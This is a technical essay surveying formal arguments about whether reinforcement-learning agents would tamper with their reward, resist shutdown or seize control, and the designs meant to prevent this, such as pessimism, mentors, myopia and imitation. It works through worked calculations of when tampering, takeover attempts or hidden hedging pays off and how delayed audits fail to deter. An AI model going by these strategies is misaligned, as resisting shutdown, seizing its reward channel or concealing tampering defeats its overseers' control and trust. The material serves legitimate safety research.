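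Being certain of its goal also does not stop an agent from trying to control its reward if the goal refers to something the agent observes. Suppose an assistant is sure that its goal is to hear its user say "perfect, that's great". It has no other hypothesis to test, but it still gains by controlling what its microphone picks up. In his essay, Cohen makes a similar criticism of current-RF optimisation, in which the agent scores its plans with its current reward function. He thinks a model-based agent would not try to alter a reward function it already knows, because it does not need to model that function as something it could change. But he thinks it would build other agents to feed it whatever observations score highest. Everitt and colleagues propose a remedy, but Cohen rejects it because he thinks it requires designers to give the agent a perfect model of the world.

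### Tampering as the optimal strategy

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter form of the argument. It states that self-preservation combined with reward tampering is the optimal strategy for maximising reward, if it is feasible, and cites the 2022 paper for the proof. Cohen is an author of both papers, so the 2025 paper isn't independent support for the 2022 one.

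This version is about which policy earns the most reward, not how an agent would discover it, so it doesn't need Assumptions 1 to 4, which concern hypotheses and experiments. Predicting that a particular learning agent will tamper still requires those assumptions.

The phrase "if feasible" also leaves out the probability of success. Suppose honest work earns r̄ per step, a successful takeover earns 1 per step, and a failed attempt leads to permanent shutdown and a reward of 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability q is worth q/(1−γ), and honest work is worth r̄/(1−γ), so the agent should make the attempt only if q is greater than r̄. The chance of success must exceed 60% for an agent that earns 0.6 per step from honest work, and 95% for one that earns 0.95. The discount factor cancels out, so a longer horizon doesn't make a single attempt more attractive, but it does make waiting more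 attractive because the agent can keep earning honest rewards until its chances improve.

Cohen thinks that agents too weak to take over would have little reason to attempt something smaller, because people would switch them off for anything that looked bad. But Bengio and colleagues mention that a leading AI developer had already seen one of its models try and fail to tamper with its reward. An ideal planner would not have made an attempt that was likely to fail and be noticed. Real systems plan less well, so their early failures could give people a warning that the theory doesn't predict.

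### Agents for which an assumption fails

Designers could avoid the conclusion by building agents for which one of the assumptions is false, but everyone is safe only if this holds for every dangerous agent that anybody runs. In an essay for a prize competition, Cohen gives a 10% chance that this will happen by luck among developers who are not aiming for it. He puts the overall risk of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more if somebody deploys artificial general intelligence by 2070. He describes his estimates as deliberately optimistic, but they are personal judgements, and other people could reasonably choose very different numbers.

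Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches and have concerns about all of them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which underlies the off-switch game, replaces rewards with observations of human behaviour. The agent assumes that people act for a purpose, infers that purpose and pursues it. But a machine has to record the behaviour and pass it on, so the agent again has two hypotheses. People may have acted to bring about the things they value, or, on the proximal hypothesis, they may have acted so that human-like actions would appear in the machine's records. An agent that accepted the proximal hypothesis would seize the machine and make sure that such actions kept appearing in its records. Cohen thinks it a bit more plausible here that an agent would dismiss this hypothesis from the start.

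Cohen would most like developers to use imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and does that. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious mistake. The drawback is that developers will want systems that do better than people. Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, are more worried about imitation. They warn that a system that only imitates human goals could still outperform people, because it can run many copies of itself and exchange information between them very quickly. An ordinary human instinct for survival might then be enough to make it dangerous.

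Quantilisation is a compromise between imitation and maximisation. A quantiliser imitates a person but chooses only from the best actions that the person might take, for example the top 1% by expected reward. Cohen told Hear This Idea that this fails if the imitation is uncertain. Suppose the model of the person gives a probability of one in a million to some extreme action, only because it can't rule the action out, and that this action has the highest expected reward. A quantiliser that chooses from the best 1% takes it once in 10,000 choices. One that chooses from the best trillionth takes it every time, as an ordinary maximiser would, because the action fills that whole fraction. As a possible repair, Cohen has worked on an imitator whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. It requests another human demonstration with the remaining probability.

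A pessimistic agent breaks Assumption 2. It keeps a set of hypotheses that all predict its past fairly well, and values each action by whichever of them predicts the least reward. If one hypothesis predicts that covering the camera leads to a reward of 0 forever, the agent leaves the camera alone, however much reward the others predict from the test. When all its options look bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it, and with time it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen expects such an agent could also surpass people. Its safety depends on how many hypotheses it keeps in the set. When he gave the interview, Cohen was having trouble getting a practical version to work, but he was encouraged by RAMBO, a system by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. In RAMBO, one neural network looks for a policy with a high reward while another looks for a plausible model of the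 world in which that policy does badly. He thought it plausible that a much larger version would be both safe and superhuman, though nobody had tried one.

Bengio and colleagues would avoid building agents where possible. Their proposed Scientist AI explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, without pursuing any goal in the world. It could help people design experiments but would gain no reward from the results. They also propose using it as a guard to check the actions of ordinary agents, a role in which it would gain nothing from a share of their reward.

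Other designs prevent the experiment instead of changing the agent's goal. An agent that stops learning after training can't learn from an experiment with a sheet of paper, so Assumption 4 fails. Cohen expects few developers to accept this limitation, because learning during deployment is so useful.

Myopia also undermines Assumption 4. If an agent cares only about its next five rewards, a test that takes one step uses up a fifth of the time that matters to it. Cohen is fairly comfortable with an agent that looks one hour ahead, but less so with longer horizons. The limit also has to be secure. If a timer enforces it, the safe horizon depends on how long the agent would need to disable the timer, which may be much less time than it would need to take over the world. Combining a short horizon with a sealed room, as BoMAI does, also undermines Assumption 5. Cohen thinks the engineering is feasible,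 but he doesn't expect developers to do it unless they already take this argument seriously or the law requires it.

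## What changes when experiments are slow, risky or irreversible

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that an agent can quickly and safely test whether its reward depends on the camera or on the box. Holding up a sheet of paper takes a second, but other tests might take months, damage something the agent needs, or lead people to switch it off. Three small calculations illustrate how delay, damage and the risk of being switched off each change the agent's decision. The numbers are invented, and the calculations don't come from the 2022 paper.

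In all three, honest work earns r̄ per step, and p is the probability the agent assigns to the proximal hypothesis, under which controlling the signal would earn 1 per step. The test shows clearly whether the proximal hypothesis is true. If it is, the agent controls its signal from then on, and if not, it goes back to honest work. The calculations also assume an agent that plans ahead, since a trial-and-error learner may never come across the test.

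### A fixed price

Suppose that H steps remain, and that the test takes one of them and lowers the agent's total reward by c. With probability p, the agent gains 1 − r̄ at each of the other H − 1 steps, so it should test when

p(1 − r̄)(H − 1) > c

If p = 0.01, r̄ = 0.5 and c, the loss from running the test, is 1, the test is worthwhile when H is greater than 201. If c is 100, H must exceed 20,001. For any fixed c, the test is worthwhile if the horizon is long enough, so this loss alone can't deter a sufficiently far-sighted agent.

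Designers have some influence through the factor 1 − r̄. If honest work earned 0.9 instead of 0.5, the agent would test only when H exceeded 1,001, because controlling the signal would bring it less extra reward. But a reward that is nearly always close to 1 leaves little room to distinguish good work from excellent work.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar decision. The agent earns a reward at every step but sees it only if it accepts a penalty, called the query cost. The paper gives the example of a clinical trial, where the rewards are patients' outcomes and measuring them takes expensive medical tests. In the simplest version, the agent has a known number of steps and at each one chooses among several options with fixed average rewards.

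The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that declines to query has the same information at the next step but a shorter horizon, so what a query would tell it can only have become less valuable. If the query cost is high enough, never querying may be best. Similarly, if the horizon has a fixed end and nothing else changes, a test of the camera that isn't worth running now won't become worthwhile later.

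A single observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that evaluates queries one at a time will undervalue them and stop too early. The agent has to evaluate the series as a whole. Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule that estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change the agent's preferred option, then compares the total penalty for those queries with what the agent expects to lose by keeping its current choice. In simulations of 10,000 steps, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across different query penalties.

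Information also has no value if it can't change what the agent does. In chess, the agent shouldn't give anything up to see the reward for the opening position, because every game starts there. Similarly, an agent that couldn't keep control of its signal would gain little by learning that the proximal hypothesis was true. The value of the test therefore depends on Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's later assumption that lasting control is possible.

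Krueger and colleagues' agent differs from the one with the camera because it counts rewards it never sees. Its designers have already decided that the reward is something other than the displayed signal. The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* extends this idea to experiments that take several steps and change the world. In its example, a machine has the goal of making paperclips inside a closed box. It uses levers on the outside to control manipulators inside, and a shutter covers the box's window. Opening the shutter shows the machine what it has made, but also sends the manipulators into chaotic motion, which ruins the result. The machine can check its methods occasionally, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and assume that the paperclips are there.

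In another of the essay's examples, no experiment helps because two states produce the same observations but different rewards. The agent doesn't know which state is the good one, so it can't learn which action to prefer, even though none of its mistakes would be permanent. The camera and the box are easier to tell apart because a sheet of paper can make them differ.

### A risk of losing everything

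The horizon matters much less if the test could end all reward. Let q be the probability that it does. Ignoring the single step that the test takes, honest work is worth r̄ for each remaining step. Testing is worth

(1 − q)[p + (1 − p)r̄]

per step, because the agent has to survive before it can benefit from what it learns. Testing is therefore worthwhile when

p(1 − r̄) > r̄q/(1 − q)

H cancels out of the condition, as the discount factor did for a takeover attempt, because a longer future increases the possible gain and loss in the same proportion. The table shows the highest risk the agent will accept.

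| p | r̄ = 0.5 | r̄ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |

An agent with p = 1 needs no test, so the last row gives the risk it would accept to gain control. If p = 0.05 and r̄ = 0.9, the agent accepts a risk of at most about 0.55%, whether it expects to run for a thousand steps or a billion.

A test can also be dangerous without destroying the agent, because it may lead to a trap, a situation that the agent can never leave and in which all later reward is low. If the trap still allowed a reward of 0.4 per step, the agent in the example would accept a risk of up to 0.99% of entering it.

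Permanent shutdown is a trap with a reward of 0, so supervision could deter this agent. People would need to catch only about one test in 180 and then switch the agent off for good. But the agent will choose the test that people are least likely to notice, and q is the agent's own estimate of the risk. An agent that has survived many earlier tests will tend to underestimate that risk, because it never observes its own shutdown.

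### A test that takes a long time

Now suppose that the test takes D steps and lowers reward by c at each of them. The agent benefits only after those D steps, so it has to discount the gain by γ^D. The total cost is c(1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ), and the expected gain is γ^D p(1 − r̄)/(1 − γ). The agent should test when

γ^D p(1 − r̄) > c(1 − γ^D)

With r̄ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the longest worthwhile tests are:

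| γ | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 steps | none |
| 0.99 | 40 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.999 | 405 steps | 48 steps |

An agent with ten times the horizon will tolerate a test about ten times as long. But the test still has to be short compared with that horizon, so people could deter the agent from running it by delaying the result.

Experiments are slow when the hypotheses they test make the same predictions for a long time. With a sheet of paper, the agent can learn within a second that the reward follows the camera, but not whether its control of the camera will last. One hypothesis may be that people will never notice the tampering, and another that they will find and undo it at the next audit. Both predict the same rewards until the audit, so an experiment that distinguishes them has to continue until then. If each step is a day and γ = 0.99, an audit six weeks away is too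 late for the agent with p = 0.1. The assumption that experimenting sacrifices little reward seems weakest for questions like this one.

However, a late punishment may not deter an agent that earns the full reward while it tampers. If people catch the agent after D steps and switch it off, its tampering is worth (1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ), compared with r̄/(1 − γ) for honest work. Tampering is better when γ^D < 1 − r̄. At γ = 0.99, this means a D of at least 69 if r̄ = 0.5, or at least 230 if r̄ = 0.9. The agent then doesn't need to learn whether people will punish it, because it discounts the future so heavily that tampering is better even if punishment is certain.

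### Optimal agents that stop exploring

AIXI makes this kind of calculation at every step. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores only where it expects the results to be useful, whereas some other agents get a bonus for seeing something new. They add that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. It may still be wrong about the environment when it stops.

Theorists describe the failure in terms of asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on its list, the gap between its value and the best value it could get from its current position shrinks to 0 over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to 0. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), proved that AIXI can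 fail to meet this standard, and extended the result to infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key idea of Orseau's proof was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. An agent with γ = 0.9 has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this second action always giving 0, and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the first step. It spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later starting points.

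With values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, always playing safe is worth 0.5. Trying the other action once at the start, and then continuing with it only if it pays, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The agent should therefore explore at first. But suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that this action will ever pay is now 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most

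(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to yield reward at step 150, the agent will still get only half the reward it could. The same bound rules out further attempts after any failure from step 9 onwards, or from step 99 onwards at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent may therefore explore for longer, but it also stops eventually.

An agent might likewise give up trying to influence its reward signal. If its early attempts failed, it might never discover that a later sensor upgrade had made the signal easy to control.

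Even temporary harm can stop an agent from exploring. Ring and Orseau argue in their Statement 5 that a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code, will stop exploring in some environments. In one such environment, action 1 is harmless and action 0 deletes the agent's code for a single step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never chooses action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent wouldn't find out. In a special case they consider, a reward agent with a delusion box acts like a survival agent, so it could also stop exploring after it took control of its reward, and miss information it needs to protect its code.

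Designers could add a routine that keeps the agent exploring, but an agent able to modify itself may have reason to delete it.

### Priors that deter the test

In these examples, the agent stops experimenting after some bad results, but with an unfortunate prior it may never start. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a prior that can hold AIXI to that policy in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They call the prior dogmatic because it makes AIXI expect very low reward if it deviates.

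The construction uses a policy π and a small number ε. It gives weight 1/(1+ε) to an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The ordinary mixture gets the remaining weight, ε/(1+ε). Deviating can bring a reward only if the ordinary mixture is right, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε) when values are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

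At ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation leads to a reward of 0 forever, so it expects deviating to be worth at most 0.0099. It therefore follows π as long as it expects following π to be worth more than 0.01. No experience can correct the belief, because the two environments' predictions are identical until the agent deviates. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to lists of environments that don't include the mixture itself.

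The prior has such a lasting effect because AIXI's actions affect what it observes. A program that only predicts a sequence sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, so changing its prior adds only a limited number of errors. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not those of the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter conclude that it may keep the bias of its prior indefinitely.

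Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior that makes AIXI indifferent to its actions. It applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, and assigns equal probability to every way of scrambling the agent's actions. No action then looks better than any other, so the agent has no reason to run a test or to avoid it. They call the construction unnatural because it requires a programming language whose shortest program is longer than m. The construction also stops working if the agent's lifetime increases while the language stays the same.

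A dogmatic prior in favour of honest work would keep AIXI from testing its camera, however little reward the test would sacrifice. This is an extreme case of the bias that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect advanced agents to lack. Its drawbacks as a safety measure are that the designers must already have a computable policy they would be happy for the agent to follow, and that the agent won't look for a better one. The agent also has little to lose by deviating if it comes to expect almost no reward from honest work.

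### Agents that never stop testing

Leike and Hutter suggest repairing AIXI by adding an exploration component. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as one option. The agent draws its hypotheses at random, so it eventually tests even a false hypothesis about an untried action. In an environment with traps, it also tries the action that destroys it.

Cohen and colleagues proved this for every asymptotically optimal agent, provided the true environment satisfies their No Heaven Assumption, which is that no sequence of actions leads to a value approaching the maximum. They first proved a "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan of limited length in that situation infinitely often.

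To see why, suppose the agent jumps off a certain ledge exactly five times and never again. There is a computable environment that matches the true one so far, but in which the sixth jump brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to be asymptotically optimal in that environment too, and it can't rule that environment out, so it has to jump again. The same argument applies after the sixth jump.

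The main theorem is that, in the long run, the agent is certain either to be destroyed or to lose access to any means of destroying itself. If some plan has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, and the opportunity keeps recurring, the agent will keep trying the plan. At a risk of 0.1% each time, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer do itself serious harm. A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents if the dangerous opportunity comes up often enough.

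The theorem covers any event, not only destruction, so a temporary attempt to tamper with the reward signal must also happen at some point or become impossible. But the theorem doesn't directly apply if the agent could secure nearly maximum reward forever, as it could with lasting control of the camera. That would violate the No Heaven Assumption. Cohen and colleagues add that the agents already known to be asymptotically optimal try everything even without the assumption.

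The textbook assumption of ergodicity avoids these problems by ruling out traps. Without it, no agent can guarantee a good result. Suppose one of two identical doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Any rule for choosing a door does badly in at least one of the two possible worlds. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard, because it compares the agent only with the best it can do from where it is now. An agent in a trap meets this standard easily, because nothing it does makes any difference. This makes it more surprising that even asymptotic optimality leads to destruction.

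One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something wonderful. He was right not to jump, and the authors think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk outweighs the expected gain. Stopping can keep an agent from being asymptotically optimal, but in a world with traps that can be a good sign.

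### Leaving risky experiments to a mentor

An agent can also let somebody else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own initiative. It hands control to a mentor for some steps when it expects to learn enough from watching, and otherwise takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The probability that it hands over control falls to 0 with time. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided its horizon doesn't keep growing.

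Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while entering a trap gave −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

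The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee may still enter a trap while trying to earn reward if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen. In the camera example, it could tamper with its signal without running a test, because its current beliefs favoured tampering.

The pessimistic agent, which judges its plans by their worst case, is also cautious when it acts for itself. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) has a 95% pessimistic agent consider its most probable models of the world, in order, until their combined probability exceeds 95%. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs. It asks the mentor when the value of the mentor's policy under this pair exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks when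 its own worst-case value is 0.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let β be the degree of pessimism and E the event. Consider a model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and call its starting weight w. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w

Before E happens, this model predicts as well as the true model, so evidence can't reduce its relative weight. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the model stays in its set, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers another plan or asks the mentor. The dogmatic prior deters AIXI by giving such a model nearly all the weight, but here the model can have very little weight because the agent judges each plan by its worst case.

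But the required pessimism may be extreme. If w, the weight the agent gives the true model, is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a set of models that covers all but a hundred-millionth of the agent's belief. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period in which the mentor acts would help by raising the true model's weight.

The designers don't have to list the events they fear. If nobody has ever held paper in front of the camera, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do it. It also has no reason to disable its off switch if this has never happened, because it assigns a worst-case value of 0 to what follows. The theorem therefore limits self-preservation as well as reward control. It requires that the event be simple enough for the agent's models to detect and that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

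The protection is weaker once a similar event has already happened. If a technician briefly covers the lens and the rewards continue, this refutes the model in which reward stays at 0 forever after the lens is covered. The theorem still applies to the narrower event of the agent covering the lens itself, but a model that predicts permanent zero reward only after that event will probably have a lower starting weight, so the agent has to be more pessimistic to get the same guarantee.

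A pessimistic agent can still behave differently from its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. This seems desirable, but it means designers can't use β to keep the agent's behaviour close to the mentor's in every respect.

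Both designs depend on the mentor avoiding disasters, which is easier than recognising them. A complicated and dangerous sequence of actions might never occur to a person, but she might also fail to see the danger if an agent proposed it. This is why Cohen and Hutter don't rely on a supervisor who watches and intervenes. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a related approach, delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent consults an advisor to avoid all the traps that the advisor knows about. None of these methods protects the agent from a trap that the mentor or advisor would fall into.

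Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to make a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring them might break her arm but won't kill her. They hope that by the time she leaves home, she can judge which unknown risks are too dangerous to investigate.

### What costly experiments leave unchanged

An agent that never runs the test may still resist shutdown. Under both hypotheses, honest work earns the same reward before any tampering, and that reward ends when the agent is turned off. If r̄ = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, shutdown loses the agent 5.4 units of future reward, so it would give up as much as 5.4 units to stay on. Under the proximal hypothesis, an agent that also controlled its reward signal would lose 9. Making experiments slow or risky can therefore remove the extra 3.6 units of incentive to resist shutdown, but not the original 5.4.

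The exceptions to self-preservation come from the agent's goal. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking a bullet. If the robot's goal includes the person's survival, being destroyed may be its best option. To recognise this, the robot needs a model that allows for different outcomes after its own death. If the model represents death as a single observation with a fixed reward, the robot can't take into account whether the person lived.

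The agent may also learn without experiments or accidents such as a dirty lens. Krueger and colleagues note that their agent can learn how its actions change the world without incurring the penalty for observing rewards, and that an optimal agent sometimes does this first to choose its queries better. An agent that repairs cameras for its users might similarly learn how easily someone could feed a false image to a computer. This would teach the agent how to exploit the proximal hypothesis, without proving that the hypothesis is true.

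If the agent can't get an answer at all, it can hedge. Suppose it works on a year-long project and gets its reward only at the end, so it can't learn from the result in time. It could do the work properly and also prepare the sensor to report a perfect score. If the preparation lowers the quality of the work by x, the hedge brings 1 under the proximal hypothesis and r̄ − x under the distal one. This is better than honest work alone when

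p(1 − r̄) > (1 − p)x

At r̄ = 0.9 and x = 0.01, the agent hedges if p is above about 9%. If the preparation doesn't affect the work, any positive p is enough. Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets an agent hedge this way without any loss to the work. A hedging agent would be hard to detect from its output, because that output would be almost as good as an honest agent's.

Sometimes the agent can't pursue reward under both hypotheses at once, for instance because tampering takes all its time. If tampering earns 1 per step under the proximal hypothesis and 0 under the distal one, its expected reward is p per step, compared with r̄ for honest work. The agent should tamper without first testing the hypotheses whenever p > r̄. This threshold is lower than Ring and Orseau's 1/(2 − r̄) because they chose the assumptions most favourable to honest work.

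Neither threshold includes what an agent loses by experimenting. An agent that earns 0.9 by honest work and is 95% sure of the proximal hypothesis will tamper even if it can't test the hypothesis first. If the attempt has a 10% chance of ending all reward, the expected reward from tampering falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the agent keeps working.

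## Whether trained agents maximise reward

In all the calculations so far, the agent estimates how much reward each option will bring and chooses the option with the highest estimate. AIXI does this by definition, but most developers don't write such a comparison into their systems. They train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers, and use rewards to adjust those numbers. The trained network may pursue reward or something that accompanied reward during training. It will also make mistakes, which the theorems about optimal agents leave out.

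### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with rewards does not generally produce an agent that wants reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

His argument mainly concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly instead of planning with a model of the world. In the simplest of these methods, the network takes an action a and receives a reward R. The training program then changes the network's parameters θ by

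Δθ = α(R − b) ∇ log π(a)

Here α is a small step size, b is the usual reward, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes the action a more likely. The action becomes more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below it. The reward sets the size and sign of the change, but the formula doesn't require the network to represent reward or aim for it.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements at those moments, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself, because training has never strengthened decisions it made to get reward. Pressing the button would even work against the robot's present goal, since the reward would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash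 away. A realistic agent preserves its goal for the same reason.

The researcher Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarked that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. Turner's argument therefore removes one motive for seizing the reward channel, but not all of them. It also has little effect on the case for self-preservation, because a robot that wants to put trash away can't do so while it is off.

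Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. In value iteration, for example, a high reward in one state raises the estimated value of the states that lead to it, and so on back to the agent's current state. The agent would therefore cross the world to take a drug if the drug brought enough reward. Turner replies that the conditions for these guarantees don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself.

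### Buttons that set the reward

In one thought experiment, whether an agent maximises reward depends heavily on how it learns. The agent can do a simple task near its starting point in a small grid. Later, in a distant part of the grid, an automatic system sets a row of buttons, and their final pattern determines the agent's reward. In 99% of episodes, the system picks a pattern that gives a reward of 1 if the agent did the task and 0 if it didn't. In the other 1%, it chooses at random between a pattern that gives 1 and one that gives 0. An agent that always does the task receives 0.995 on average, while one that waits for the system to finish and then sets the buttons to a pattern that gives 1 always receives 1.

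An agent that improves only by trial and error may complete its task reliably but have only one button pattern in a thousand that gives a reward of 1. Pressing at random then almost always replaces the task's reward of 1 with a reward of 0, so training makes pressing less likely, and the agent may never find the right pattern. If instead half the patterns give a reward of 1 and the agent completes the task only once in ten attempts, it averages about 0.10 by working and 0.5 by pressing at random. Training then makes pressing more likely, and the agent can gradually learn to choose better patterns.

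A planner can learn which button patterns give reward by watching the automatic system, without having to press the right buttons by luck. In about one episode in 200, the reward doesn't match what the agent did, which is evidence for the proximal hypothesis that reward depends on the buttons. Once the planner knows the rule, it can work out that setting the buttons itself gives a reward of 1. This is only 0.005 more per episode than it gets from honest work, so a planner that lost more than that by walking to the buttons would leave them alone. It would gain more if it could also save effort by skipping the task.

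Turner accepts that an agent which happens to press a reward button early in training will become more likely to press it again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict how pressing it would affect the agent itself, because he expects the agent to have other goals by then. This would keep a trial-and-error learner from forming the habit, but it would not protect people from a planner that scores its plans by expected reward, which has more reason to press the button once it understands what the button does.

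### Can an agent earn high reward without aiming for it?

Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward, but he doesn't think training real systems leads towards AIXI. He suspects the important factor is how much of a system's computation consists of searching through plans while it runs.

Cohen defended the opposite view on the podcast Hear This Idea. He doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He gives the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, which must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do. Cohen calls that observation reward, and the agent can interfere with whatever delivers it.

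Turner and Cohen disagree partly over words. Turner would describe a chess program as simply wanting to win, while Cohen would describe it as convinced that its reward comes from winning. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Cohen prefers his because it shows how strongly the program must favour one explanation of its rewards over the others. In these terms, Turner's robot is an agent that never seriously considers the proximal hypothesis. Whether training often produces such agents is an empirical question.

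Another argument that trained agents will seek reward is that training selects for whatever earns the most reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as much as seeking reward. He points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim.

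Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide to future training methods because it is slow and can test a trait only in situations that actually occur. For example, it hasn't had time to adapt human motives to sperm banks. A training program with a good model of the world could generate situations in which pursuing a familiar goal would not earn the reward, then adjust the agent to do well in them. This seems a strong reply to the example of the red object, since a few generated rooms with other red objects would distinguish between the possible goals. It supports Cohen's conclusion about tampering only if the generated situations include tampering and the program scores them by the reward the agent would receive.

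### Agents that plan and keep learning

*“The Era of Experience” Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses agents that plan with a model and keep learning throughout their lives. Byrnes distinguishes the reward function, which scores what has happened, from the learned value function, which scores plans before the agent carries them out. Each new experience brings the value function closer to the reward function, but the two can differ on anything the agent hasn't tried.

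Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward function would give the drug a high score, but the person's value function gives a low score to the plan of taking it, and the value function determines the decision. Some people take medicines such as naltrexone, which in Byrnes's terms edits the reward function to match the value function.

Byrnes expects agents of this kind to want the noticeable things in the world that have usually come just before reward. If the reward comes from a red button on the wall, the agent will want someone to press the button and will take control of the button if it can. A video of the button won't satisfy the agent for long, because no reward follows the video and the agent learns that it isn't the real thing. But the agent won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it knows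 exactly how the wire works.

This restraint lasts only until the agent tries the wire. Suppose it values a button press at 1 and shorting the wire at −1, because that would ruin the button. An accident then shorts the wire and brings a reward of 10. If each experience moves the agent's estimate halfway to the result, it now values shorting the wire at 4.5 and will want to do it again. A commenter objected that a slightly more intelligent agent would shift its attention from the button to the wire without any accident. Byrnes replied that people don't become addicted to a drug by understanding how it works.

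Byrnes is no more reassured than Cohen, because an agent that wants the button pressed has nearly the same reasons to resist interference as one that wants reward. If an agent's reward depends on the steps a fitness tracker records, it may attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Learning can correct the value function after a bad plan, but too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its reward function. An agent's untested values therefore matter most for irreversible actions, which it can't safely try.

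### Goals that fit the training

Turner's and Byrnes's arguments leave open which goal an agent will have in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) study training-compatible goals, those consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their paper among the formal arguments that agents will resist shutdown.

The idea narrows the range of random goals in the power-seeking theorems, but only for situations that training covered. If the agent never encountered shutdown or the other end states it can now reach, and we treat their unknown values alike, it is as likely to accept shutdown as an agent whose goal was picked entirely at random. If training gave shutdown a high value, the agent will probably accept it. The outcome therefore depends on whether training covered shutdown and whether the agent carries over what it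 learned there.

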